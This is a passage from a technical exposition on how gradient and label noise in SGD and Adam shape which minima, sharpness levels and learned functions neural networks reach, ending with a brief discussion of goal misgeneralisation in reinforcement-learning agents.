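The lasso penalty that label noise creates in a diagonal linear network is one case of a more general effect. In a model with a single output and squared error, label noise makes SGD drift along the manifold of minimisers toward less sharp points. Sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian, which is the total curvature of the loss over all the weights. This drift is the best-supported version of the claim that SGD tends to find flat minima. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and many researchers expect such a solution to do well on new data. With several outputs, however, label noise can push SGD toward sharper minima, and flat minima do not always give good predictions.

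### Fast jitter and slow drift

Suppose the model fits every training example, and the program adds fresh errors of variance v to the labels at every step. The gradient on one example is then −ε∇f, where ε is the label error and ∇f is the gradient of the model's output. The noise covariance Σ is therefore v times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples. At an exact fit this average is also the Hessian H of the loss, so

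Σ = vH.

The noise is strong in steep directions and absent along the manifold, where the loss is flat. The weights therefore jitter across the manifold but not along it. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²vh/B. The variance of the displacement settles at

λ/(2 − ηh), with λ = ηv/B.

For small steps this is λ/2 whatever the curvature, because a steeper direction has more noise and a proportionally stronger pull back.

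The jitter causes a drift. Take a model with two weights, a and x, and the loss ½(1 + a²)x². The minimisers form the line x = 0, and the curvature across it is 1 + a². On the line, the slope in the a direction is zero. At a distance x from the line, the slope is ax², so gradient descent moves a toward zero from either side. With η = 0.1, v = 1 and batches of one example, x² averages about 0.05. Each step then shrinks a by about 0.5%, so a halves in about 140 steps. At η = 0.01, the average x² and the step size are both ten times smaller, so halving a takes about 14,000 steps.

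In general, jitter of variance λ/2 in every curved direction raises the average loss by (λ/4) Tr H, and the weights drift down the gradient of this increase. Since Tr Σ = v Tr H, the increase equals the last term of the entropic loss. The product model uvx, where v is now the second weight, drifts toward equal weights for this reason. If x has mean square 1, the model's sharpness is u² + v², which falls from 4.25 at (2, ½) to 2 at (1, 1).

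Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to larger steps, for which the jitter is wider in steep directions. The penalty on a curvature h changes from λh/4 to

−(λ/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2).

At η = 0.1, the two penalties are nearly equal for h = 1. The second penalty is about three times as large as the first for h = 19 and infinite at h = 20, where gradient descent becomes unstable.

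### Proofs that cover the whole drift

The jitter settles within about 1/η steps, but the drift, like other noise-induced drifts in SGD, takes about 1/η² steps. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) credits Blanc and colleagues (2020) with the first analysis of this drift. That analysis covered only η^(−1.6) steps, which at η = 0.01 is about 1,600 of the 10,000 needed. In that time, the sharpness falls by order η^0.4, which vanishes as the learning rate shrinks.

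Damian and colleagues combined many such local analyses to prove that SGD with label noise comes close to a point where the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, though this need not be the flattest minimiser. Li and colleagues proved that, as η goes to zero, the distribution of SGD's position after T/η² steps converges to that of the solution to an explicit equation on the manifold. This theorem covers the long time scale that the standard guarantee for the SDE leaves out, but only in that limit.

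They show that the drift is another Itô correction by tracking the point Φ(θ) on the manifold where noiseless descent from θ would end, instead of the weights θ themselves. Moving down the gradient doesn't change Φ, so the large gradient term disappears from the equation. Itô's chain rule then leaves the drift, a term with the second derivatives of Φ multiplied by the noise covariance.

The theorem allows any noise covariance, and the covariance determines which minimisers SGD drifts toward. With noise of equal strength in all directions, the weights wander randomly along the manifold and drift toward a lower sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures. This sum is the same for curvatures of 1 and 100 as for 10 and 10, so the drift doesn't distinguish them, whereas label noise pushes the weights toward the second pair, whose trace is 20 instead of 101. For some covariances SGD doesn't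 descend any fixed function, and Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which it cycles forever.

Label noise can also reduce the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues applied the result to the diagonal linear network, with a true answer that depends on κ of the d inputs. From almost any starting point, SGD with label noise and a small enough constant learning rate recovers the truth from about κ ln d examples, up to a constant factor. With d = 10,000 and κ = 5, κ ln d is about 46. Full-data gradient descent from very large initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 1,000 examples, its expected error is still at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero. Gradient descent from small initial weights also finds sparse fits, so the advantage of label noise is that it doesn't depend on the starting point.

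Damian and colleagues tested the drift in a larger network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but did poorly on new ones. The first came from full-batch descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The second came from training on random labels and then on the true ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%. Ordinary SGD would stay at either solution because every batch gradient vanishes there. When they flipped labels at random with probability 0.2, SGD left both solutions and the trace of the Hessian fell. Test accuracy rose from 76% to the level that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start, and from 48% to within one percentage point of that level.

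Accuracy and flatness were strongly correlated in these runs. But both changed as training went on, so the experiment is better evidence that label noise helps than that flatness is the reason it helps.

### When some outputs are noisier than others

The relation Σ = vH relies on a single noise variance v. A model with several outputs can have a different variance vⱼ for each output j. If the errors in different outputs are independent, then at an exact fit

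sharpness = Σⱼ E|∇fⱼ|²,

gradient variance = Σⱼ vⱼ E|∇fⱼ|².

The sums run over outputs, and E averages over examples. SGD favours low gradient variance, which gives noisy outputs more weight. SGD can therefore greatly increase the sharpness from a quiet output to slightly reduce the sharpness from a noisy one.

In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu and colleagues show by exact calculation that, in deep linear networks, the minimiser with the lowest gradient variance is also the flattest only if the label noise is equal in all outputs. They assume that SGD reaches this lowest-variance minimiser.

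A two-layer network with two outputs is enough to show the difference. Its task is to return two independent inputs, each with variance 1, unchanged. The label noise has variance 32/17 (about 1.88) in one output and 2/17 (about 0.12) in the other, so the average is 1. By the fourth-root law, the first layer multiplies the noisy coordinate by 1.17 and the quiet one by 0.59, and the second layer undoes this scaling. If the first layer multiplies a coordinate by m, that coordinate adds 2(m² + 1/m²) to the sharpness and 2(m² + vⱼ/m²) to the gradient variance, where vⱼ is the coordinate's label-noise variance. The table compares the selected solution with the flattest one, in which neither layer changes the signal.

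| Quantity | Flattest solution | Solution SGD selects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance, noisy coordinate | 5.76 | 5.49 |
| Gradient variance, quiet coordinate | 2.24 | 1.37 |
| Gradient variance, total | 8.00 | 6.86 |
| Sharpness, noisy coordinate | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Sharpness, quiet coordinate | 4.00 | 6.52 |
| Sharpness, total | 8.00 | 10.72 |

Most of the change comes from the quiet coordinate, which the second layer amplifies by 1.71. The amplification adds little gradient noise because the label errors there are small, but it has its full effect on sharpness because the curvature doesn't depend on those errors.

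Sharpness grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal. For a three-layer network and noise with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the theory gives a sharpness of about 258, compared with a minimum of 12.

The final sharpness in this model doesn't depend on where training starts, so whether a run sharpens or flattens depends only on whether it starts at a flatter or sharper point than where it ends. The change in sharpness during training is therefore a poor measure of which solutions SGD prefers. It is more informative to compare the final sharpness with the lowest sharpness among solutions that fit the data.

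### Tests in small networks

Xu and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks with these two noise levels, and the networks became sharper during training. When the noise on both outputs had a standard deviation of 10, the networks settled at the minimum sharpness. The team also switched from SGD to full-batch descent partway through a run with unequal noise, and the sharpening stopped. This is strong evidence that gradient noise caused the sharpening, but they report the switch only for linear networks.

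Unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, including a two-layer ReLU network, a recurrent network (which processes a sequence one element at a time) and a transformer (the type of architecture used in language models). In most of these tests, the network learned to imitate a larger "teacher" network of the same type. For the transformer, the label noise had a standard deviation of 4 in one output and 0.04 in the others. Another ReLU network learned to classify handwritten digits, with noise ten times as strong for five of the digits as for the other five. The effect appeared with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

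A weakness of these tests is that the team made the noise unequal by lowering it in only some outputs, which also reduced the total noise. In the linear theory, only the ratios between the noise levels affect the final sharpness, but in a nonlinear network, weaker noise might flatten the solution less. A comparison at equal total noise would separate the effect of unequal noise from that of weaker noise.

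Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise might explain why transformers sharpen when they learn language, because common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They didn't test this on a language model. Their theory also assumes a small learning rate, and they expect a very large one could suppress the sharpening.

### Sharpening without noise

Networks also sharpen when every step uses all the data, so gradient noise can't be the only cause. Research on this effect usually measures sharpness by the largest curvature in any direction instead of the trace. Gradient descent is stable only if this curvature is at most 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest curvature rises to 2/η during full-batch training, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly (as described in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis,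 2026). The rise is called progressive sharpening, and the stage that follows is called the edge of stability.

When the curvature exceeds 2/η, the weights swing from side to side along the steepest direction with growing amplitude. They don't diverge, because large swings reduce the curvature. As in the model with loss ½(1 + a²)x², a displacement x across the valley pushes the weights toward places where the valley is less steep, at a rate proportional to x². Here the displacement comes from instability instead of label noise.

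With small batches, noise contributes to these swings, so they reach the necessary size at a lower curvature. Liao and colleagues calculate that the largest curvature settles below 2/η by

ηβs²/(4α).

Here s² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction, α is the rate at which descent on the loss raises the curvature, and β is how strongly the swings lower the curvature. If α and β stay the same, halving the batch size doubles s² and therefore the gap. The team reports that the formula agreed with measurements on several types of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identify a different quantity that does settle at 2/η under SGD, namely the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches.

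At the same learning rate, SGD therefore tends to end at flatter solutions than full-batch descent, as Huang and Deng conclude in their review. They add that unequal label noise can reverse this tendency. Two interventions can distinguish sharpening caused by unequal label noise from progressive sharpening. Switching to full-batch training stops the sharpening caused by noise but lets progressive sharpening continue up to 2/η. Lowering the learning rate η raises the 2/η limit, whereas in the linear model with unequal noise it slows the sharpening without changing the final value.

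*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that progressive sharpening occurs only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to rise. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports progressive sharpening in language models with seven billion parameters.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the edge of stability in language models with up to 787 million parameters. At various points in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further steps. They first removed the directions in which the loss curves downward, since the approximation diverges there at any learning rate. At most of these points, the learning rate at which the simulation began to diverge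 was close to the one used in training. In one example, the simulation was stable at the training rate but diverged at a rate 20% higher. The edge of stability disappeared when the learning rate became small, for instance late in training, or when the batches were small enough.

### Does flatness predict performance on new data?

In the two-coordinate example, the solutions with sharpness 8 and 10.72 compute the same function, so they make the same predictions on any data. Rescaling the weights can produce a much larger difference in sharpness. In the product model, the weights (1, 1) have a sharpness of 2 and the weights (100, 0.01) a sharpness of 10,000, but both pairs compute x. Rescaling can make a good solution arbitrarily sharp and a bad solution flatter, so sharpness alone is weak evidence of how well a solution performs. Dinh and colleagues made this argument for ReLU networks in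 2017.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, partly answer the objection by asking how flat a bad solution can become. They study two-layer networks with more neurons than examples, where the correct answers depend on only a few directions in the input. For each exact fit, they calculate the lowest sharpness that any rescaling can reach. In a ReLU network where each neuron's incoming weight vector has length 1, this minimum is proportional to the sum of the absolute outgoing weights, which has the same form as the lasso penalty.

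Neurons that point away from the relevant directions can still fit the examples, but only with larger outgoing weights. For ReLU networks, even the flattest version of such a fit has at least about √n times the lowest possible sharpness, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Vardhan and colleagues also prove that if the training labels contain very little noise and the network can closely represent the true function, every fit near the minimum sharpness performs well on new data.

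The condition on noise is strict. With m neurons and n examples, the standard deviation of the label errors must be somewhat below order 1/√(mn). In the team's experiments, which used 5,000 neurons and 500 examples, 1/√(mn) is about 0.0006, while the correct labels are of order 1. The condition applies to permanent errors in the training set, so fresh label noise around correct labels, as in the theory of slow drift, doesn't violate it. The theorem also doesn't show that SGD reaches one of the flattest fits, and in one experiment with a ReLU network the flattest fit did not perform well.

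The evidence from other studies is also divided. Vardhan and colleagues cite experiments in which flatness correlated strongly with performance on new data, as well as training methods that seek flat minima and improve performance. But they also cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the correlation depends on the model. Other researchers have constructed flat solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Vardhan and colleagues point out that these constructions need inputs with only two possible values per coordinate, so they may not apply to more typical data.

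The regression with a single training example, inputs (1, 2) and answer 2, shows why the data matter. In a diagonal linear network, the lowest possible sharpness for given coefficients is proportional to |β₁| + 4|β₂|. This gives 2 for the fit (2, 0), 3.6 for (0.4, 0.8) and 4 for (0, 1). The flattest fit is therefore (2, 0), which is also the fit that persistent label noise leads to. With only one example, the flattest fit uses only the input with the smaller value, whether or not that input is the relevant one. With the κ ln d examples that Li and colleagues require, and inputs that are independent and of similar size, the flattest fit is the true sparse solution.

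## Image classifiers and language models: how much the noise decides in practice

In a regression with a known answer, researchers can check which solution SGD reached. Nobody knows the best weights for a practical image classifier or language model, so researchers train the model again with less gradient noise and check whether its accuracy or predictions change. The result depends mainly on whether the model trains on the same data more than once.

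### Many passes over the same images

Small batches have long had a reputation for producing better image classifiers than large ones. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether this advantage requires random batches. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, first with ordinary SGD and then with the full dataset at every step. Full-data training did much worse at first, so they changed it in stages.

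| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full data, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full data, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| As above, with a cap on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| As above, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the original 20-point gap had little to do with noise. The first full-data run took only one step per epoch, and more steps and more stable training recovered about 18 points. The penalty in the last row is the extra term in the entropic loss, computed over fixed blocks of 32 images without random sampling. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty gave 93.75%, so the penalty added about two points. Blocks of 128 images, the batch size SGD had used, gave 95.54%.

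These runs still altered the images at random, a common way to enlarge a dataset. Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness too by preparing ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-data training then reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD 95.20%. They also ran SGD with the batches in the same order every epoch, which lowered accuracy only to 95.25%. That small loss came mostly from batch normalization, since the loss nearly disappeared with a type of normalization that ignores the rest of the batch.

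The useful part of the noise in this network therefore seems to be its average push toward weights where the batch gradients are small, which a deterministic penalty can replace. Adding the penalty to SGD hardly changed its accuracy (95.81%), as expected if SGD already contains it. Full-data training with simple artificial noise did much worse, reaching 61% when the noise was additive and 79% when it was multiplicative. The comparison is only of accuracy, so the penalty and the noise may still lead to different weights.

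### One pass over fresh data

Large language models are often trained on each piece of text only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared this with training on repeated data. They used the image classifiers ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m (five million synthetic images) and ConvNext-T on ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on web text from C4.

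For the repeated-data runs, they cut the datasets to 50,000 images, 128,000 images and about 100 million tokens (word pieces). Larger batches lowered the loss faster at first, but the runs with smaller batches eventually overtook them. With fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps, and small batches never caught up. (The "fresh" ImageNet runs were an approximation, with ten passes over randomly altered images.)

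Lower noise could have led to a different and better solution, or it could have sped up progress toward the same one. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the "golden path". To test it, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64, then reduced the noise by switching to batches of 512 after 2,880 steps (60% of the run). The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a model trained with batches of 512 throughout, shifted in time. When they switched from 512 to 64 instead, the loss rose and then followed the curve for batches of 64, also shifted in time.

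They also compared the functions the networks had learned. For each test input, they calculated half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two models assigned to the possible answers. After the switch to large batches, a model differed from a low-noise model with the same loss about as much as two low-noise models with different random starts differed from each other. This was true of both GPT-2-small and the ResNet-18, whose batch size rose from 32 to 512 after 1,500 steps. Without the switch, the noisier model continued to differ more from the low-noise model.

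Noise is therefore unlikely to have a large, lasting effect on the function in these two cases. A small effect could go unnoticed because models with different random starts already give different outputs. The supporting theorem adds little evidence because it assumes a quadratic loss and noise of constant strength, conditions that produce no noise-induced drift. Some biases can still matter with fresh data, since Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay could improve performance in a single pass.

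Their results resemble those for deep linear networks trained on fresh examples, where Corlouer and colleagues found that noise delayed the learning of each mode without changing the order. But the optimizer complicates the comparison for GPT-2-small.

### What Adam does to the noise

Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for language models. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by −ηm/√v. Gradient noise therefore affects both m and the divisor √v. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how many steps each average effectively covers. With β₂ = 0.999, v reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps.

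In 2022, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived SDEs for Adam and for RMSprop, which is Adam without the average m. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the equations for RMSprop are

dθ = −P⁻¹(∇L dt + σ₀Σ^(1/2) dW), with P = σ₀√u,

du = c(diag Σ − u) dt.

Here u is a rescaled version of v, diag Σ contains the noise variance of each weight's gradient, and σ₀ is the learning rate times the overall noise scale. The constant c = (1 − β₂)/η² determines how quickly u adjusts. One step corresponds to a time of η², compared with η for SGD. Full Adam has a third equation, for m. The derivation assumes that the noise is much larger than the full gradient.

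Once u matches diag Σ, the random motion of each weight has the same strength everywhere. In the box with a quiet and a noisy half, a weight would then spend equal time in each half, whereas under SGD it spends 80% of its time in the quiet one. But if the weight crossed between the halves much faster than v adjusts, the divisor would be nearly the same in both, and the weight would still behave as it does under SGD. So with Adam, noise-induced selection depends on how quickly the divisor responds, much as the drift in the electrical circuit depended on the delay in its feedback.

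The noise also slows the descent. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, show this for sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by exactly η up or down. If the noise is normally distributed, independent across weights and much larger than the gradient, the equation is approximately

dθ = −√(2/π) Σ^(−1/2)∇L dt + √η dW.

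Doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves the speed of sign descent but leaves the average speed of SGD unchanged. Sign descent also tolerates extreme noise. With one type of infinite-variance noise, the factor in the drift falls only from 0.80 to 0.71. The team also derived SDEs for AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay), which closely followed the loss of a transformer trained on handwritten digits and of a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

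Under this equation, a quiet well is still preferred over a noisy one of the same depth, but less strongly than under SGD. In the earlier example, the noisy well had twice the noise variance of the quiet one, and the climbs out of the quiet and noisy wells contributed 10 and 5 to the exponent. Under sign descent, the contribution is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If the quiet well still contributes 10, the noisy one contributes 7.1, and the preference falls from a factor of 148 to about 19.

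Adam's scaling also weakens the GPT-2 experiment as a test of noise. When noise dominates, Malladi and colleagues' calculation for a constant gradient gives a random spread of η√k after k steps, whatever the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 makes the average movement √8, or about 2.8, times as fast but leaves the random movement about the same size, so a time-shifted loss curve is unsurprising. The ResNet-18 run is better evidence because it used SGD with momentum, where a batch 16 times larger divides the noise variance by 16.

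### Which solutions Adam prefers

An ordinary SDE gives little direct information about which solution training selects, as Princeton University's *How to Scale Hyperparameters as Batch Size Increases* points out. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, therefore derived an equation for Adam's slow motion along the manifold of minimisers. With label noise, SGD favours a small sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian, while Adam favours a small sum of their square roots. The proof covers about 1/η² steps and assumes that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to η².

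In a diagonal linear network trained on the single regression example with inputs (1, 2) and answer 2, SGD with label noise minimises |β₁| + 4|β₂|, whereas Adam minimises √|β₁| + 2√|β₂|.

| Exact fit | Quantity for SGD | Quantity for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 3.6 | 2.42 |
| (0, 1) | 4.0 | 2.00 |

Adam's quantity has a local minimum at each sparse fit, so Adam may stop at either one, while SGD's quantity decreases steadily toward (2, 0). In the paper's simulations of diagonal networks, Adam needed less data than SGD to recover a sparse ground truth. Adam had no such advantage in recovering a matrix with a deep linear network, probably because its quantity doesn't favour matrices built from few modes.

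Most training runs spend much of their time away from any manifold of minimisers. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, studied this earlier stage. Without noise, Adam behaves as if it had an additional penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, a rough measure of sharpness, with a strength proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

For the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means full-data Adam is pushed toward sharper regions. For β₂ = 0.95, the value is only −10.

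Batch noise adds a positive term proportional to N/G, the same ratio of noise variance to squared full gradient that limits the linear scaling rule. As β₂ rises, this term grows at about 2N/G times the rate at which the full-data term falls, so the two changes cancel when N/G is about ½. Raising β₂ should lead to flatter regions when batches are smaller than the size at which the changes cancel, and to sharper regions when they are larger. The calculation uses one average noise ratio instead of a separate ratio for each weight and drops several smaller terms, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

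Cattaneo and Shigida found this reversal in a small transformer that they trained on WikiText-2 until it overfitted, and in a Llama-3 model with 280 million parameters that they trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating a batch. They measured the Llama model's sharpness at the end of training on 1,024 held-out sequences. As β₂ increased, sharpness moved in opposite directions for small and large batches.

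This is recent evidence that batch noise can affect curvature even in a single pass, but it doesn't establish that noise selected a different function. The constant β₂ also affects how well training lowers the loss, and the models did not all end with the same loss. Comparing their predictions at equal loss, as Vyas and colleagues did, would help separate the two effects.

### How long the starting weights matter

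A selection effect needs time to overcome the influence of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues measured this influence in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (May 2026). They trained ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. For each training method, they recorded the spread, the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst starting scales.

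With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but their average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference.

Das and colleagues explain this with the product of two weights. In that example, Kη²/b determines how far batch noise shrinks the difference between the squared weights, where K is the number of steps, η the learning rate and b the batch size. The table uses this formula for their SGD runs without momentum or added weight decay, ignoring the gradual decrease in the learning rate.

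| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Kη²/b | Spread in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread stays large while Kη²/b is far below 1 and is much smaller when Kη²/b exceeds 1. The number of epochs predicts the spread poorly by comparison. Still, increasing Kη²/b a hundredfold, from 4.7 to 470, only halves the remaining spread, so the formula gives only a rough time scale.

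Other parts of training, such as Adam and weight decay, can remove the dependence faster. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the spread was 4.3 points for batches of 128 and 1.6 for batches of 16. Adam's time scale is Kη, because dividing by √v changes the difference between the squared weights at first order in η. For weight decay of strength λ, the time scale is Kηλ. At a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, the spread was 17.4 points when Kηλ was 0.94 and less than one point when it was 4.7.

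A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered images eliminated the spread and reached 94.2% accuracy. Noise may not have been the cause, because Kηλ was about 3 in that run even without the increase from momentum.

Batch normalization makes the spread harder to interpret. Multiplying the weights before a normalization layer by 25 leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Each SGD step is then 625 times smaller relative to the size of the weights. Networks with large starting weights may therefore have done badly because their weights hardly changed direction, rather than because of a lasting preference for one solution over another.

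### Can slow selection finish within a training run?

As a rough estimate from the product model, SGD with persistent noise halves the imbalance between the two weights in about 0.69B/(η²s²) steps, where s² is the variance of the single-example gradient with respect to the product. Momentum of 0.9 cuts this time by a factor of 100. The table assumes s² = 1 and a constant learning rate.

| Run | Learning rate | Momentum | Batch size | Steps available | Steps to halve the imbalance |
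|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das, ResNet-9, 300 epochs | 0.001 | none | 128 | 94,000 | 89 million |
| Das, ResNet-9, 5,000 epochs | 0.001 | none | 128 | 1.6 million | 89 million |
| Das, ResNet-9, 300 epochs | 0.01 | none | 16 | 750,000 | 110,000 |
| Geiping, ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 128 | 117,000 | 89 |
| Vyas, ResNet-18, before the switch | 0.05 | 0.9 | 32 | 1,500 | 89 |
| Vyas, ResNet-18, large batches throughout | 0.05 | 0.9 | 512 | 12,000 | 1,400 |

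Slow selection is far too slow to matter in the first two runs, but easily fast enough in Geiping's if the noise persists. As a classifier fits its training images, however, the gradients on individual examples shrink, and so does the noise. In Geiping's run, the halving time grows from 89 steps at s² = 1 to 8,900 at s² = 0.01 and 890,000 at s² = 0.0001, which is longer than the whole run. Lowering the learning rate slows selection further. Without persistent label noise, most of the selection must therefore happen while the network still makes errors, before it reaches a manifold of minimisers.

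For Adam, the size of the weights matters more than the size of the gradients. If noise dominates, k steps at learning rate η move a weight a random distance of about η√k, so a weight of size w needs about (w/η)² steps to move by its own size. Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small for about 4,800 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0006. At that rate, a weight of size 1 would need 2.8 million steps, but one of size 0.02, a common starting size in such models, would need only about 1,100. Text is never fully predictable, so the noise persists. The run was long enough for noise to change small weights substantially, although the loss was still falling and the gradient was moving them too.

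The last two rows of the table also show a limit of comparing batch sizes. If s² stayed near 1, the imbalance would have halved about 17 times before the switch and about 8 times in the run with large batches. Both runs would then have ended close to the same balanced weights, so their agreement would not rule out that noise had imposed the same preference on both. Detecting such a preference would require a comparison run in which noise has no time to select a solution, for example one that uses the full data at every step or a much lower learning rate, stopped at the same loss.

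## Could gradient noise affect which goals or heuristics are learned?

Two networks can have the same loss and accuracy but rely on different things. One image classifier might recognise cows by their shape, another by the grass around them. A heuristic here means a feature of the input such that changing it alone changes the network's output. An internal goal is also identified by behaviour. Suppose two outcomes always occurred together in training. If an agent reliably pursues one of them when they no longer occur together, that outcome counts as its goal here. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied such a test to agents trained by reward, placing them in new environments with two objects and recording how often they chose each one.

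### When training fits two goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent played a video game and received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that earns a high reward in training but is wrong in new situations. The reward was correct, but the training levels didn't distinguish between collecting the coin and reaching the end.

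A few levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough to teach the right one. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always goes to the end still earns about 99.9% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising the average reward can produce the wrong goal when such levels are rare enough. It proposes minimising the largest regret across levels, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward in a level, so that a rare level counts as much as a common one.

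Two agents with equal training rewards can have different gradient noise, because the noise depends on the weights as well as the behaviour. This difference could influence which goal an agent learns.

### Same function, or only the same training behaviour

Noise can affect which internal arrangement a network learns among those that compute the same function on every input, or which function it learns among those that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. The safety question concerns the second effect, but most of the solvable models concern the first. For example, noise in the identity networks of Arditi and colleagues changed how the computation was divided among the layers but not the function the network computed.

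The first kind of choice can still matter if someone fine-tunes the network later. For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and stores each coefficient as a product of two weights. Two networks both have coefficients of 1, but network A stores both as (1, 1), while network B stores the second as (4, ¼). They compute the same function. Suppose we then fine-tune both on one example with inputs (1, 1) and a new target of 1, using very small steps without noise. A coefficient changes at a rate proportional to the sum of its two squared weights, which is 2 for a balanced pair and about 16 for the unbalanced one. Network A ends with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and network B with (0.89, 0.11), so they now give different answers on the input (1, 0). Earlier noise that balanced the weights would therefore have affected what the network learned later.

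Internal arrangements also matter for interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. In the identity networks, minimising the entropic loss leaves the hidden layer free to rotate, so a direction that carries one input in one run may carry a mixture of inputs in another. A detector built for the network from one run could therefore fail on the network from another, even though both behave identically.

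Two small models address the choice between functions. The first is the regression with inputs (1, 2) and answer 2. Suppose the smaller input is the cue an engineer wants the model to use and the larger is a misleading shortcut. Training from small weights without noise leads to the shortcut, while persistent label noise leads to the intended cue. If the shortcut has the smaller value instead, label noise leads to the shortcut, so the choice depends on the scale of the cues rather than on which one is intended.

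The second is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) proves that batch size alone can change which minimum the network reaches. SGD with any batch smaller than the dataset ends at a solution aligned with a single training example, while gradient descent on the full dataset ends close to the direction of the random starting weights.

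A minimal model with one neuron and two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows the role of noise. The neuron has a weight vector w and returns w(w·x). If w has length 1 and makes an angle φ with the first example, the squared errors on the two examples are sin²φ and cos²φ. These add up to 1, so the total loss is the same at every angle. The gradients of the two errors with respect to φ are sin 2φ and −sin 2φ, which are zero only when w lies along an axis. With batches of one example, SGD therefore moves w back and forth randomly until it settles on an axis. For small steps the angle doesn't drift on average, so a run that starts at 30 degrees has about a one in three chance of ending at the second example.

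Here noise alone determines which function the network learns. The situation differs slightly from the coin game because the solutions have the same total loss but different errors on individual examples.

### A weak heuristic

The threshold at which noise switches off a neuron can be applied to a heuristic that is only slightly useful. Take a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight of equal size. Let the signal be the slope of the best straight line from the cue to the answer, and set it to 0.01. The label noise has variance 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The neuron can learn the heuristic only if the signal exceeds

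ηv/(2B),

where v is the variance of the label noise.

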